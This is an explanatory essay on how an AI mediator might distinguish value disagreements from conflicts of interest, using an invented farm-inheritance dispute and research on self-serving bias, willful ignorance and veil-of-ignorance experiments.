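# How an AI mediator can separate value disagreement from conflicts of interest

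## Two kinds of dispute and the mediator's job

A mediator is a third party who helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. Human mediators work on divorces, quarrels between neighbours, labour disputes and wars. An AI system can take the same role, questioning each side and drafting terms for both to consider. Much depends on the mediator's early judgement of what divides the parties. Some disputes are about what is right and others are about who gets what, but people often use the language of right and wrong in both.

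A remedy for a conflict of interest can make a value disagreement worse. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a Leiden dissertation on mediation, Illes (2021) writes that a pay rise may satisfy an employee who feels overworked, but offering a Muslim employee a higher salary to stop wearing her hijab at work may provoke moral outrage. A mediator can also make the opposite mistake and spend weeks discussing principles with people whose dispute is really about money.

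### Two counterfactual tests

In an invented case, Ana and Ben inherit a $900,000 farm in equal shares. Ana lives on the farm and says family land must never be sold. Ben lives in a city and says equal heirs must be treated equally.

A value disagreement is a dispute that would remain if neither party had anything to gain or lose by its outcome. In the farm dispute, this would mean that Ana had an equally good home elsewhere, Ben had all the money he wanted, and the outcome made no difference to either of their lives. If Ana still objected to a sale, and Ben still objected to one heir enjoying a farm that both inherited, they would be disagreeing about values.

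A conflict of interests is a dispute that would remain if the parties agreed on every fact and every value, because each wants what the other would lose. Suppose Ben came to share Ana's feeling for family land, and Ana came to care about equality between heirs exactly as much as Ben does. Ana would still want the house, and Ben would still own half of a place he does not live in. (Lawyers also use "conflict of interest" for a professional's compromised loyalty, which is a separate subject.)

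Both tests rely on the idea of a stake, meaning what a party personally gains or loses from an outcome, in money, status, comfort or anything else. A stake can't include the suffering people feel when others break a principle they hold, because then every value disagreement would be a conflict of interests by definition. The political scientist R. J. Rummel more or less accepted that result in *Conflict In The Sociocultural Field* (1976), where he treated an interest as anything of the form "I want x" and concluded that conflicts over ideas are always conflicts of interest. He still saw "an important distinction between conflicts over scarce resources, values, and facts", but he treated it as a distinction between types of interest. A mediator who adopted his terms would still have to tell those types apart.

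Disputes about facts need separate treatment because they can survive the removal of every stake, so the first test does not screen them out. Two historians with nothing to gain can argue for years over whether Newton invented the calculus without disagreeing about values. Rummel, who gives this example, did not count such an argument as a conflict, because two people can share the truth without either having less of it. It becomes a conflict when someone's standing depends on being right. If Ana thinks the farm would sell for $700,000 and Ben thinks $1.1 million, an appraiser can help them, but can't tell them how much equality matters.

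The mediation scholar Christopher Moore proposed different remedies for conflicts over data, values and interests, which the University of Western Ontario's *Sources of Conflict* summarizes. Data conflicts call for an agreed way to collect and assess evidence, or for an outside expert. Value conflicts may need an agreement to disagree, or a larger goal that both sides share. Interest conflicts call for clarifying what each side wants and looking for terms that serve both. Moore also listed conflicts rooted in relationships and in social structure, and his categories can overlap.

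Values and stakes overlap too. In a mixed dispute both keep the parties apart, and they can do so in two ways. Ana's principle and her need for a home might each be enough to make her refuse a sale, in which case a mediator who finds her another house has solved half the problem. Or she might refuse only because of the two together: with another home she would let the principle go, and if she thought a sale was right she would move out. Then a good answer to either concern ends the dispute. With the facts agreed, the possibilities look like this:

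| Would the dispute survive if nobody had a stake? | Would it survive if the parties shared all their values? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Value disagreement |
| No | Yes | Conflict of interests |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed dispute, where values and stakes are each enough to sustain it |
| No | No | Mixed dispute, where it takes both to sustain it |

### Where the distinction comes from

The mathematician Anatol Rapoport offered an early version of this distinction in his book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He later explained in *Three Modes of Conflict* (1978) that the aim in a fight is to hurt or scare the opponent, in a game to outwit him, and in a debate to convince him. A conflict of interests resembles a game, while disagreements about values and about facts both count as debates.

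Rapoport proposed two rules for an honest debate. Before arguing, each side must state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, then name conditions under which the other's view would be justified. Often the two sides then disagree only about whether those conditions hold, and evidence can help with that. Rapoport did not expect the method to resolve every debate. *A Study of Conflict Resolution in Criminal Justice* (O'Leary and Ryan, 1969) summarises a 1968 experiment on a related technique, in which people present each other's viewpoint. The technique worked less well than direct discussion when people's positions were extreme and the issue touched central moral values.

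In the lecture, Rapoport, who had written a book on telling games from debates, also revised his view of the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union. He had once believed it was mainly about ideology. By 1978 he thought the rulers of both countries cared much more about a global game of strategy, even though politicians and propaganda on each side still described a struggle of ideas.

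In sociology, the distinction goes back to the Norwegian Vilhelm Aubert. In *Competition and dissensus*, Aubert (1963) wrote of "two types of conflict and of conflict resolution", separating, by Rummel's account, conflicts of interests from conflicts of values or facts. In *Thinking Disputes*, Cain and Kulcsar (1981–82) credit Aubert and his contemporary Torstein Eckhoff with working out the difference between mediation and adjudication, in categories that later students of disputes adopted with little change. They add that Aubert and Eckhoff's work grew out of speculative philosophy, without systematic fieldwork. Its worth depends on whether the categories are coherent and give some insight.

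O'Leary and Ryan tried similar categories on officials. They brought together 31 police and probation officials from eight cities in the north-eastern United States for four days and gave them questionnaires about their differences. One item said that policy should put more emphasis on community treatment and less on sending offenders to prison. On a scale from −3 to +3, the probation officials averaged +2.81 and the police −0.07. That looks like a disagreement about values, but the shift would probably also have brought probation agencies work and money, since they supervise offenders in the community. O'Leary and Ryan warned against treating dissensus and differing interests as separate things, and preferred to see them as different perspectives on much the same conflict.

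Four years later, Druckman and Zechmeister (1973), in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, examined how the two interact. They defined a conflict of interest as a difference between two parties' preferences for how to distribute a scarce resource, and argued that it intensifies when the parties explicitly derive their positions from opposed values. On this view, Ana makes her dispute with Ben harder to settle when she moves from "I need somewhere to live" to "family land must never be sold", even if she still wants the same thing. The paper also described how such conflicts change over time. Differences within each camp tend to shrink, which sharpens the conflict between the camps, while loyalties that cut across the camps soften it.

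In 1977 Druckman and colleagues placed conflicts on a continuum from pure conflicts over resources to pure conflicts over values, with mixed disputes in between. Illes, who describes this continuum, notes that real conflicts are often mixed. A quarrel about money, for example, can include beliefs about the right way to divide it. But a single continuum can't show that a dispute is strongly about both, because moving towards one end means moving away from the other. Ana may have both a deep conviction and a home to lose. A mediator can avoid this problem by asking about values and stakes separately.

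### Positions, alternatives and trades

Negotiation research has terms for what people want and what they can get elsewhere, which the sale of a used car can illustrate. A position is what a party demands, as distinct from the reasons for demanding it. When the seller says "$9,500, take it or leave it", she is stating her position. Every extra $100 she gets is $100 more that the buyer pays.

The seller's outside alternative is the best she can do without this agreement, say $7,000 from a dealer. Negotiation texts call this the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no agreement. If the buyer would have to pay $10,000 for an equally good car elsewhere, then without a deal the seller gets $7,000 and the buyer gets a car for $10,000. Any price between those two makes both better off. The joint gain, the total benefit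 of agreeing compared with not agreeing, is $3,000 whatever the price, and the haggling decides only how they split it.

The two sides have more room to agree when they are negotiating over more than one issue. Each can give way on what matters less to it and gain on what matters more, which negotiation texts call logrolling. For example, the seller includes winter tyres she has no use for, and the buyer, who has the cash ready, pays today.

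Where no such trade exists, the parties can still look for an objective standard. *Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation*, a guide to the method of Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton, gives the example of an insurance claim for a wrecked car, where every dollar the owner receives is a dollar the company pays. It suggests that both sides first agree on a standard, such as the published "blue book" price, and use it to determine the settlement.

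People who argue only over positions can miss an agreement that is open to them. De Dreu (2014), in *Negotiating Deals*, observes that negotiators reach mutually beneficial agreements more easily when they consider both sides' long-term interests than when they focus on their current positions. In the farm dispute, Ana demands that nobody sell the land and Ben demands equal treatment. Taken literally, these demands may be compatible, because Ana could keep the farm and pay Ben for his half over several years. Whether she can afford this is a question of fact, but only she can decide whether a transfer from one heir to another counts as selling family land.

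### Mediator, arbitrator, negotiator

William Ury's project The Third Side, in its page *Mediator*, describes a mediator as someone who leaves aside the question of who is right, looks for what the quarrel is really about and helps the two sides settle it. That may differ from the opening complaint. Illes recounts a case in which a man complained of loud noise from the married couple next door. As they talked, it emerged that he was really reporting domestic violence, and that he and the husband held different beliefs about the equality of men and women. Quiet evenings would have met his stated demand and left his objection standing. (The wife's safety was also at stake in that room, more heavily than anything of his, so even this case is less purely about values than it first appears.)

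Mediators normally try to identify the type of conflict and the issue at the intake stage, before the formal sessions begin. They differ in how much this guides their choice of technique afterwards. Of the 19 Dutch mediators Illes and her colleagues interviewed about value conflicts, 11 said they chose a technique by interpreting or analysing the conflict. Others relied on intuition or on what suited their personality, and three said they used the same tactics in every dispute. The sample is small, and the interviews cannot show which group got better results.

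An AI mediator would use the diagnosis to decide whether to ask Ana and Ben about prices and dates or to discuss each principle properly first. It would also have to treat the diagnosis as provisional, since either of them can walk out if it acts on a wrong one.

An arbitrator hears both sides and issues a decision they have agreed in advance to accept. For an AI in this role, the diagnosis would show the basis for its ruling. It can apply a standard that both heirs recognise to set the price of Ben's half, but it has to rank two values to decide between keeping land in the family and treating heirs equally. Unless the will, a contract or the law has already ranked them, the ranking comes from the AI and the people who built it.

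A negotiator who acts for one side would use the same information differently. Ben's AI agent would use it to judge whether Ana would give up her "never" for a good enough offer, and so how hard to push. Ana might tell a mediator in confidence what offer she would accept. If the mediator used that to get Ben better terms, it would be working for him rather than mediating.

### When a principle suits the person who states it

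Ana's principle would keep her in her home, and Ben's would give him the full benefit of his $450,000. If they swapped principles, each would be arguing against their own stake. Both may have picked a moral argument to fit what they want, but this pattern doesn't prove that they did.

The conclusion does not follow. Ana may have come to her principle because it suits her, but a person who believes that land should stay in the family is also more likely to stay on it. Or a childhood spent working the land could have given her both the belief and the home. Ben may have believed in equal shares long before there was anything to share.

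When a person's stated principle matches her interest, the match is weak evidence of whether she really holds the principle. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mediator begins by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Ana holds hers. If she does, she will certainly say so. If she doesn't, and only wants to keep her home, there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that she will say it anyway. By Bayes' rule, hearing her say it should raise the mediator's estimate of her sincerity from 50 percent to about 56. If she had argued for a sale that would make her lose the house, the evidence of sincerity would be much stronger, because few people say such a thing without meaning it.

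Ana can mean everything she says about family land and still have a stake in the dispute, because she has nowhere else to live. The result of the calculation depends mostly on the 80 percent figure, which represents how readily people adopt a moral claim when they benefit from it. Researchers can study this.

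## How far moral claims follow the speaker's stakes

### Choosing the fairness rule that pays

Researchers can test how readily people adopt a convenient principle by giving them a stake and seeing whether their moral views change. *Equity or equality?* (DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2014) did this with a typing job for pairs of participants. The typist transcribed three paragraphs, and the checker transcribed one of the same three. If the two versions matched, the pair earned a cash reward. The typist then chose between splitting it equally and splitting it according to the work done, which gave the typist 75 percent.

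Most typists took the 75 percent. They also rated the split by work as fairer and more moral, while checkers rated the equal split higher. The researchers asked for ratings both before and after assigning the roles. According to Newswise's *People Change Their Moral Values to Benefit Themselves Over Others* (2014), a press release on the study, people's ratings moved within a few minutes towards the rule that paid them more. Typists had only had their stake for minutes, so it very probably caused the change in their ratings.

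In the last experiment both partners transcribed a single paragraph, so neither could argue that more work earned them a larger share. 78 percent of typists shared the money equally, and their moral judgments no longer shifted in their own favour. People seem to judge in their own favour when a respectable principle supports it, and much less when none does. Heirs usually have several such principles to choose from, including equal shares, need, and years of work on the farm.

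*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an older experiment that gives an idea of the size of the effect. David Messick and Keith Sentis told people that one worker had been paid $25 for seven hours and asked what another should get for ten. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average. Those who imagined the other person in that role said $30.29, a real difference but one of less than $5. Pay strictly by the hour would have been $35.71 and equal pay $25, so the second group's average fell about halfway between two defensible rules.

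Some people change their fairness principles to suit their own interests. *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, a study of how people divide money when one of them is richer, calls them moral opportunists. They switched between two egalitarian principles, choosing whichever cost them less. Because both principles reduced inequality, anyone who saw only one of their choices would have thought they were acting on principle.

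### Two estimates of one accident

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge what is fair, or what is likely, in one's own favour. Babcock and Loewenstein studied its effect on negotiations for much of the 1990s, often using the same invented lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car.

In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students formed 49 pairs of plaintiff and defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000, and the pair had 30 minutes to settle. Each side was charged $5,000 in simulated legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff would get the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file, which was $30,560. The students did not know this figure. Before negotiating, each student guessed the award and was rewarded if the guess was close.

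In the 26 pairs that negotiated without special preparation, plaintiffs' guesses exceeded defendants' by about $21,800 on average, and nine pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers first asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap fell to about $4,700, and only one pair failed to settle. Across both groups, the gap averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

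A guess about a judge's award is a belief about a fact, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about moral claims. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) studied judgments of fairness directly, using a bargaining game in which failure to agree started a strike that cost both sides money. Negotiators' views of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and strikes lasted longer when this bias was stronger. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports the same bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

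### Choosing not to know who gets hurt

People can also protect a convenient view by not learning how it harms someone else. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. "Moral wiggle room" is their term for the freedom people gain to act selfishly when the consequences of their actions are unclear.

In an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, players chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. In one version of the game, a second person got $1 under A and $5 under B, so being generous cost the player a dollar. In the other version, A was better for both people. Players did not know which version they were playing but could find out for free by clicking a button. According to Grossman and Hua's review, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025), 44 percent of players chose without clicking. Players who could see all the payoffs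 from the start were significantly more generous. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40 percent of people avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. The second figure matters more to a mediator, since it means that roughly one decision in six turned from generous to selfish because the player could avoid the information.

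The rate varies widely with the setting. Grossman and Hua report rates from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies, and cite others that did not find the effect, including studies of Norwegian samples and of donations. Some players who don't click are probably just not paying attention. But people readily look when the information can't oblige them to give anything up, which suggests that many of the others are avoiding it on purpose.

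In the farm dispute, Ben might never ask where Ana would live after a sale. He could be avoiding a fact that would make his principle harder to defend, or the question might not have occurred to him. The mediator can tell him where she would live without knowing which explanation is right.

### Lying about a motive and believing a convenient principle

A typist who says that pay should follow work may be lying to hide that she wants the money, or she may have come to believe it without noticing that she would have thought otherwise as a checker. The ratings in the typing experiment can't distinguish a lying typist from a sincere one, because both would give the same answer.

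The lawsuit experiment gives better evidence of sincerity. The students earned more for accurate guesses, so a plaintiff who expected an award of $30,000 had no reason to write down $50,000. Their guesses still favoured their own side. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute this to selective evaluation of information, in which each side gives more weight to the parts of the file that help it. In earlier work they told people about the bias, but this changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

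*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that a person can hold on to a biased belief much more easily when all of his peers share it. If Ben discusses the farm only with friends who live in cities and own no land, he may never hear a good argument for Ana's side.

A mediator can handle lies more easily than sincere beliefs that may be shaped by self-interest. A liar has to keep track of both her real reason and her stated one, and in a confidential session she may drop the principle and name the sum she wants. A sincere person says the same thing in private as in public, and the suggestion that she is really after money will offend her. Asked whether she would hold the same view with the positions reversed, she will honestly say yes, and she may be wrong. Even a perfect lie detector could show only that she believes what she says, not whether the belief depends on her stake. A mediator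 therefore needs questions that don't rely on people knowing their own motives.

People can also keep a belief after losing the stake that led them to adopt it, and the belief then counts as a value like any other. The typing experiment gave people a stake but did not take it away, so it can't show how often this happens.

### Self-interest and political opinions

There is also evidence that people follow their principles when doing so costs them money. *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production* reports experiments in which group members paid into a shared fund and split the returns equally, whatever each had paid in. This rule tempts people to pay in little and benefit from others' contributions, yet people with more egalitarian views of fairness paid in more. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose some participants to write down why equal sharing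 is fair and others to write down why it is unfair. The first group then contributed more. Moral reasons therefore affected what people did with their money, although it is a little worrying that a short writing exercise was enough to change how much they contributed.

The best-known evidence against the premise comes from surveys. Around 1990 the political psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed studies that compared people's material interest in a policy with their opinion of it. They concluded that self-interest usually had only a weak effect, except where the stakes were large and clear, and that party loyalty and ideology predicted opinions much better. In 2008 *The American Voter Revisited* described a consensus among scholars that self-interest "is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices".

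In the ProSocial World essay *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self-Interest*, Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, who also worked on the typing experiment, dispute the claim that unemployed people do not particularly favour policies that would help them. In a large American survey, roughly three quarters of the unemployed said the government should ensure a decent standard of living for people without work, compared with less than half of full-time workers. More than half of the unemployed wanted higher spending on unemployment benefits, compared with about a quarter of full-time workers.

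These differences are large, but someone who knew only whether a person had a job would still often guess that person's opinion wrongly. Nearly half of the unemployed did not ask for higher benefits, and about a quarter of full-time workers did, though they had no immediate need of them.

Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, argue that earlier researchers defined self-interest too narrowly and treated the interests of a person's group as something separate. Under that definition, an unemployed man who favours unemployment benefits is self-interested, but a member of a religious minority who opposes discrimination against it is not, although both stand to gain. Weeden and Kurzban also include future benefits and ways of life in self-interest. For example, a young person who has casual sex and wants to put off having children has an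 interest in legal abortion, even without planning to have one.

Their wider definition is closer to what a mediator means by a stake, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Religious people tend to live differently from others and to hold different moral beliefs, so a link between someone's sex life and their view of abortion might come from their interests, their values or both.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Weeden and Kurzban did not consider how large the interests were. He wrote on Econlib (2015) that if volunteers work in a soup kitchen once a week and get one free McDonald's lunch a year, it would be silly to say they do it for the burger. He also argued that education may change people's opinions by giving them more reasonable beliefs about what policies do, not only by changing their interests.

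Much of the argument is about whether researchers should hold ideology constant. Suppose a business owner opposes a tax and calls herself a conservative. If she was a conservative before she went into business, a study that ignores ideology will attribute her opinion to her stake, even though she would have held it anyway. If owning the business made her a conservative, a study that adjusts for ideology will miss part of her stake's effect. Caplan, in *Rejoinder to Weeden*, wanted the adjustment. He said the results would count against his own view if both ideology and the other standard controls had small effects and adding them shrank the estimated effects of self-interest by less than 25 percent. Weeden and Kurzban reply that measures of self-interest are usually more plausible causes of opinions than ideology, party or values are. A single survey can't settle this because it doesn't show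 whether the stake or the ideology came first.

The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Chong, Citrin, and Conley*, a 2001 paper by Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley argues that people with a clear stake in an issue take positions that fit it, while people without one respond more to arguments about the good of society. Kurzban himself told Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine, in *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, that self-interest may not matter in areas far from everyday concerns. Most survey questions are about policies that would affect the respondent little or not at all. Ana and Ben are arguing over $900,000 and a house, so weak effects of self-interest in surveys are little reason to expect weak effects in their case.

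### Practical reasons for a moral objection

People can also present moral objections as practical complaints. Illes's neighbour complained about noise but was really objecting to how a man treated his wife. Similarly, a resident who thinks gambling is wrong might oppose a casino on her street by talking about parking at the planning hearing, because the planning board can act on parking but not on the morality of gambling. If a mediator takes her at her word and finds more parking spaces, she will then object to the traffic, because she still thinks gambling is wrong.

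People do this without meaning to mislead anyone. Around 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Many students said it was wrong because a child might have birth defects. When the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, they tended to drop that reason but still say it was wrong. Haidt took this as a sign that the judgment had come first. Edward Royzman and colleagues later questioned that reading after finding that many people did not believe the siblings would come to no harm. The resident may likewise believe the casino will bring traffic, even though its owners say it won't.

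Neither group measured how often people in real disputes present a moral objection as a practical one. It probably depends on the setting. Courts, insurers and planning boards deal with costs and damage, so people who bring them a moral objection have a reason to restate it in those terms. But in a family quarrel, a claim about right and wrong usually sounds better than a request for money.

### What to expect before asking anything

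No study in this literature gives the share of moral disputes that are really about stakes. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, a study of a game in which richer and poorer players paid into a common fund. The researchers asked the players what each group ought to contribute, and sorted the answers by the principle behind them:

| Principle behind the answer | Richer players | Poorer players |
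|---|---|---|
| Progressive (asks relatively more of the rich) | 7.2% | 23.0% |
| Equal | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| Regressive (asks relatively more of the poor) | 31.5% | 15.0% |

Suppose that the two groups were otherwise alike, and that being rich or poor never moved anyone's answer against their own interest. Then 15.0 of the 31.5 percent of richer players who favoured the rich would have done so even if they had been poor, and 7.2 of the 23.0 percent of poorer players who favoured the poor would have done so even if they had been rich. On these assumptions, between half and 70 percent of the answers that suited the speaker depended on the speaker's position. But such answers were a minority in both groups, and about three in five players in each group chose the equal principle. Wealth also had no significant effect on the actual amounts that players called fair.

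A mediator should not apply these percentages to a divorce or an inheritance, where the sums are far larger and the parties have known each other for years. The disputes that reach a mediator are also unrepresentative. In the lawsuit experiment, the pairs who failed to settle were the ones whose estimates differed most, which suggests that self-serving bias is more common among people who need a mediator than among people in general. But strong moral convictions can also stop people from settling, so a failed negotiation doesn't show which of the two caused it.

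The evidence supports different expectations for different kinds of dispute. When people are dividing money or property and more than one fairness rule is plausible, a mediator should expect their stakes to have influenced which rule they prefer, and expect them to be mostly sincere in preferring it. It should expect less influence when only one rule is plausible, as when two people did the same work. On public policies that hardly affect the speaker's life, stakes predict opinions poorly. The experiments on sharing money provide no base rate for objections to how other people live or to what someone wears at work.

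Ben's demand for equal treatment is a rule for dividing property, much like the ones in the experiments. Ana's belief that family land must never be sold is not such a rule, and nobody has measured how readily people adopt a belief like hers when it lets them keep a house. A mediator that relied on the research alone might therefore be more suspicious of Ben than of Ana, just because psychologists have studied claims like his more often.

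## Questions that separate values from stakes

A mediator can learn more by asking Ana what she would say about family land in other circumstances, since asking whether she means what she says reveals little. It first has to settle disagreements about facts and hear each party's reasons in private. It can then ask Ana whether she would still object if she had no stake in the outcome, whether she would still object if she and Ben switched roles, and whether she applies the same principle to other people's property. It should ask Ben the same questions.

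### Getting the facts out of the way

If Ana bought out Ben's half of the farm, she would pay $350,000 by her estimate of the farm's price and $550,000 by his. Each may attribute the other's figure to greed, but they can't find out who is right by bargaining. The social theorist Elster (2005) makes this point in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* about wage talks, in which the two sides argue about forecast inflation and the firm's finances. He writes that people can no more negotiate over such things than over tomorrow's weather.

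They can, however, agree on terms that depend on how the fact turns out. Ana might promise to pay Ben half of whatever an appraiser they both trust says the farm is worth. Neither of them would gain anything by exaggerating. If Ana believes her own estimate, she should expect to pay $350,000 and have no objection to the formula. If she does object, she may be less sure of the estimate than she sounds, or she may be afraid of a bill she can't pay, and the mediator can ask which. The terms should depend on something that neither party controls, because a price based on next year's harvest, for example, would reward Ana for farming badly.

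Once the two have agreed on the formula, the mediator may do well to leave the appraisal until later, because a sum of money can change what people call fair. In *A matter of principle or a matter of money* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026), 334 participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. A third party then redistributed the tokens within each pair or left them alone. Participants rated the fairness of the result knowing only that each token was worth between one and six cents, and rated it again after learning the exact values. Their fairness ratings of the same division rose by about 0.11 points on a seven-point scale for each extra euro they turned out to get. This shift was small and did not appear among the 140 people who had received exactly the division they had earlier called fair, but the participants had far less than $200,000 at stake.

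### Asking why, in private

Once Ana has announced a principle in front of Ben, she will find it embarrassing to retreat from it. Elster cites James Madison on the convention that drafted the US constitution behind closed doors in 1787. Madison later said that if the members had committed themselves in public, they would have felt that consistency required them to keep their positions. In private, nobody felt bound to an opinion that no longer convinced him.

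Many mediators work this way. In *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professionals, of whom 13 said they meet privately with each side (caucuses) and 17 said they use open-ended questions. One explained the purpose with a story from mediation textbooks, in which two people fight over an orange until someone asks why they want it and learns that one needs the pulp and the other the rind. Another imagined a quarrel over the thermostat that stems from an uncle's death from pneumonia.

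Parties can posture in private too, and an AI mediator may be easy to fool. Garcia Ayala and colleagues sketched an AI agent that would chart both sides' demands on a screen during a session. They realised that if a lawyer made an extreme demand as a tactic, the agent would plot it as though his client needed it, making the two sides look further apart than they were. A business mediator in the study dealt with such lawyers by turning to the executives who had to make the decision.

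The mediator needs a full list from Ana of what she would lose in a sale. It may include the house, her income and her standing as the one who kept the farm going. The next question has to set aside everything on that list, so any stake she leaves out will look like a value.

### Taking the stake away

The mediator can ask Ana whether she would still object to a sale if she received an equally good home nearby. If she would not, her objection depended on her home, though it may have depended on her principle too. The mediator can check this by asking whether she would move if she came to think a sale was right.

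If she would still object, she may be defending a value, or she may have a stake that a new house can't replace, such as the kitchen she grew up in. The mediator can tell these apart by imagining a case that protects her stake but violates the principle. Suppose a stranger buys the farm, but Ana may live and work there for the rest of her life. She keeps the kitchen and the income, but the land leaves the family. If she still objects, her objection is hard to explain by anything she personally stands to lose. For Ben, the mediator can ask whether he would still mind Ana having the whole farm if he received $450,000 from an unrelated source.

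A party who wants a better price can fake an answer by insisting that no other home would ever do. The bluff is risky, because a mediator who believes it will stop looking for houses and stop asking Ben to help pay for one. If Ana wants a better house, she can't ask for it later without contradicting herself. The mediator can make the bluff riskier by asking whether she would accept a legal restriction that also stopped her from selling the farm. Someone who wants the land to stay in the family should welcome this, while someone who hopes to sell at a profit in ten years would lose by it. The question would not expose a person who only wants to go on living there. The mediator should keep all of this hypothetical, since a real offer of money can cause offence.

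### Changing places

The mediator can ask Ana whether she would still say that family land must never be sold if she were the heir in the city and Ben lived on the farm. If she says no, the mediator learns a lot, because the answer hurts her case. A yes is weaker evidence, because she can easily lie and even an honest yes may be wrong.

People are less likely to say yes carelessly when a question is detailed. The mediator can describe the city heir's rent and debts, and ask Ana to write down what that person should ask for. It can also pose a case in which her principle would cost her money. Suppose an aunt plans to leave Ana and Ben the flat that Ben lives in. If heirs must never sell family property, Ana will get no cash from the flat. She may reply that land is different from flats. She could be right, but the mediator should notice if every exception she makes happens to save her money.

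### Choosing without knowing one's place

Changing places puts Ana in only one other position. In a more general version, the mediator asks her to choose a rule without knowing which position she will have, so that she can't favour her own. Philosophers call this the veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both used it, but they disagreed about which rule people would choose. Harsanyi assumed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and picks the rule with the highest average outcome. In Rawls's version, the chooser ignores the odds and picks the rule under which the worst-off person does best, a strategy called maximin.

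Suppose we score how well each heir ends up from 0 to 100. An immediate sale leaves the heir on the farm at 40 and the heir in the city at 100, an average of 70. A buyout over ten years leaves both at 60. Harsanyi's chooser would prefer the sale, and Rawls's would prefer the buyout. They disagree even though neither has a stake, which is why the veil is useful for diagnosis. If Ana and Ben choose the same rule when they imagine not knowing who lives on the farm, their stakes were causing the disagreement. If they still disagree, the cause may be their values or their attitudes to risk.

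A mediator needs a thin veil. Ana should imagine not knowing which heir she is but keep her beliefs about family land, because if she sets those aside too, there is no value left to detect. Rawls's veil is thicker. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, his choosers don't even know their own psychological dispositions. Elster notes in *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) that Harsanyi also assumed a very thick veil and that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin preferred a thinner one.

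Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put 34 groups of five students behind a veil of ignorance, in an experiment described in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). The students ranked four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income as far as possible, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a cap on inequality. After they had picked a principle, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of five income classes and paid them a dollar for every $10,000 of income. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) report that this work found support for mixed principles, which combine a floor with maximisation, a result that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi had predicted.

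Weidinger and colleagues ran five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. Each also chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the richest. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others learned it only afterwards.

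Participants who did not know their field chose to help the worst-off more often than those who did. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, their odds of doing so were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. Two smaller studies gave ratios of 9.3 and 4.5, with wide margins of error. The effect did not appear in the last study, where the researchers called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. The exercise may therefore be of little use if a mediator shows Ana and Ben a chart of outcomes without stating the principle behind each.

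After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. This amounts to a role swap, and many participants failed it. In the second study, some participants chose to help poor fields and then drew a rich one. Only 30 percent of those who had known their first field was poor kept their principle, compared with 66 percent of those who had chosen behind the veil. Most people who had chosen the largest total harvest and then drew a poor field changed their minds in both groups, with 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others keeping their principle.

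So about two thirds of the people who had knowingly chosen a principle that suited them dropped it when it stopped suiting them, and said so openly. They were anonymous, they could earn at most £1.50 from the harvest, and the second choice was hypothetical. Ana has a house to protect and would probably be less candid.

In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices behind the veil accounted for 51 percent of the variation in those choices, compared with 6.5 percent for their attitude to risk. This suggests that the choices reflected more than a dislike of gambling, but participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. A bigger worry for a mediator is that the veil may change people's values as well as reveal them, since it moved participants towards one value, priority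 for the worst-off. If Ana and Ben agreed behind a veil, the mediator might have produced part of that agreement itself, in a direction that favours Ana if she has nowhere else to live.

### Applying the principle to strangers

The mediator can also ask Ana to apply her principle to a case in which she has no stake. For example, two cousins in another county inherit an orchard. One lives there and the other wants to sell. If Ana thinks they should sell, either she doesn't believe that family land must never be sold, or she believes it only about her own family's land. If she thinks they should keep it, she has applied her principle where she has nothing to gain.

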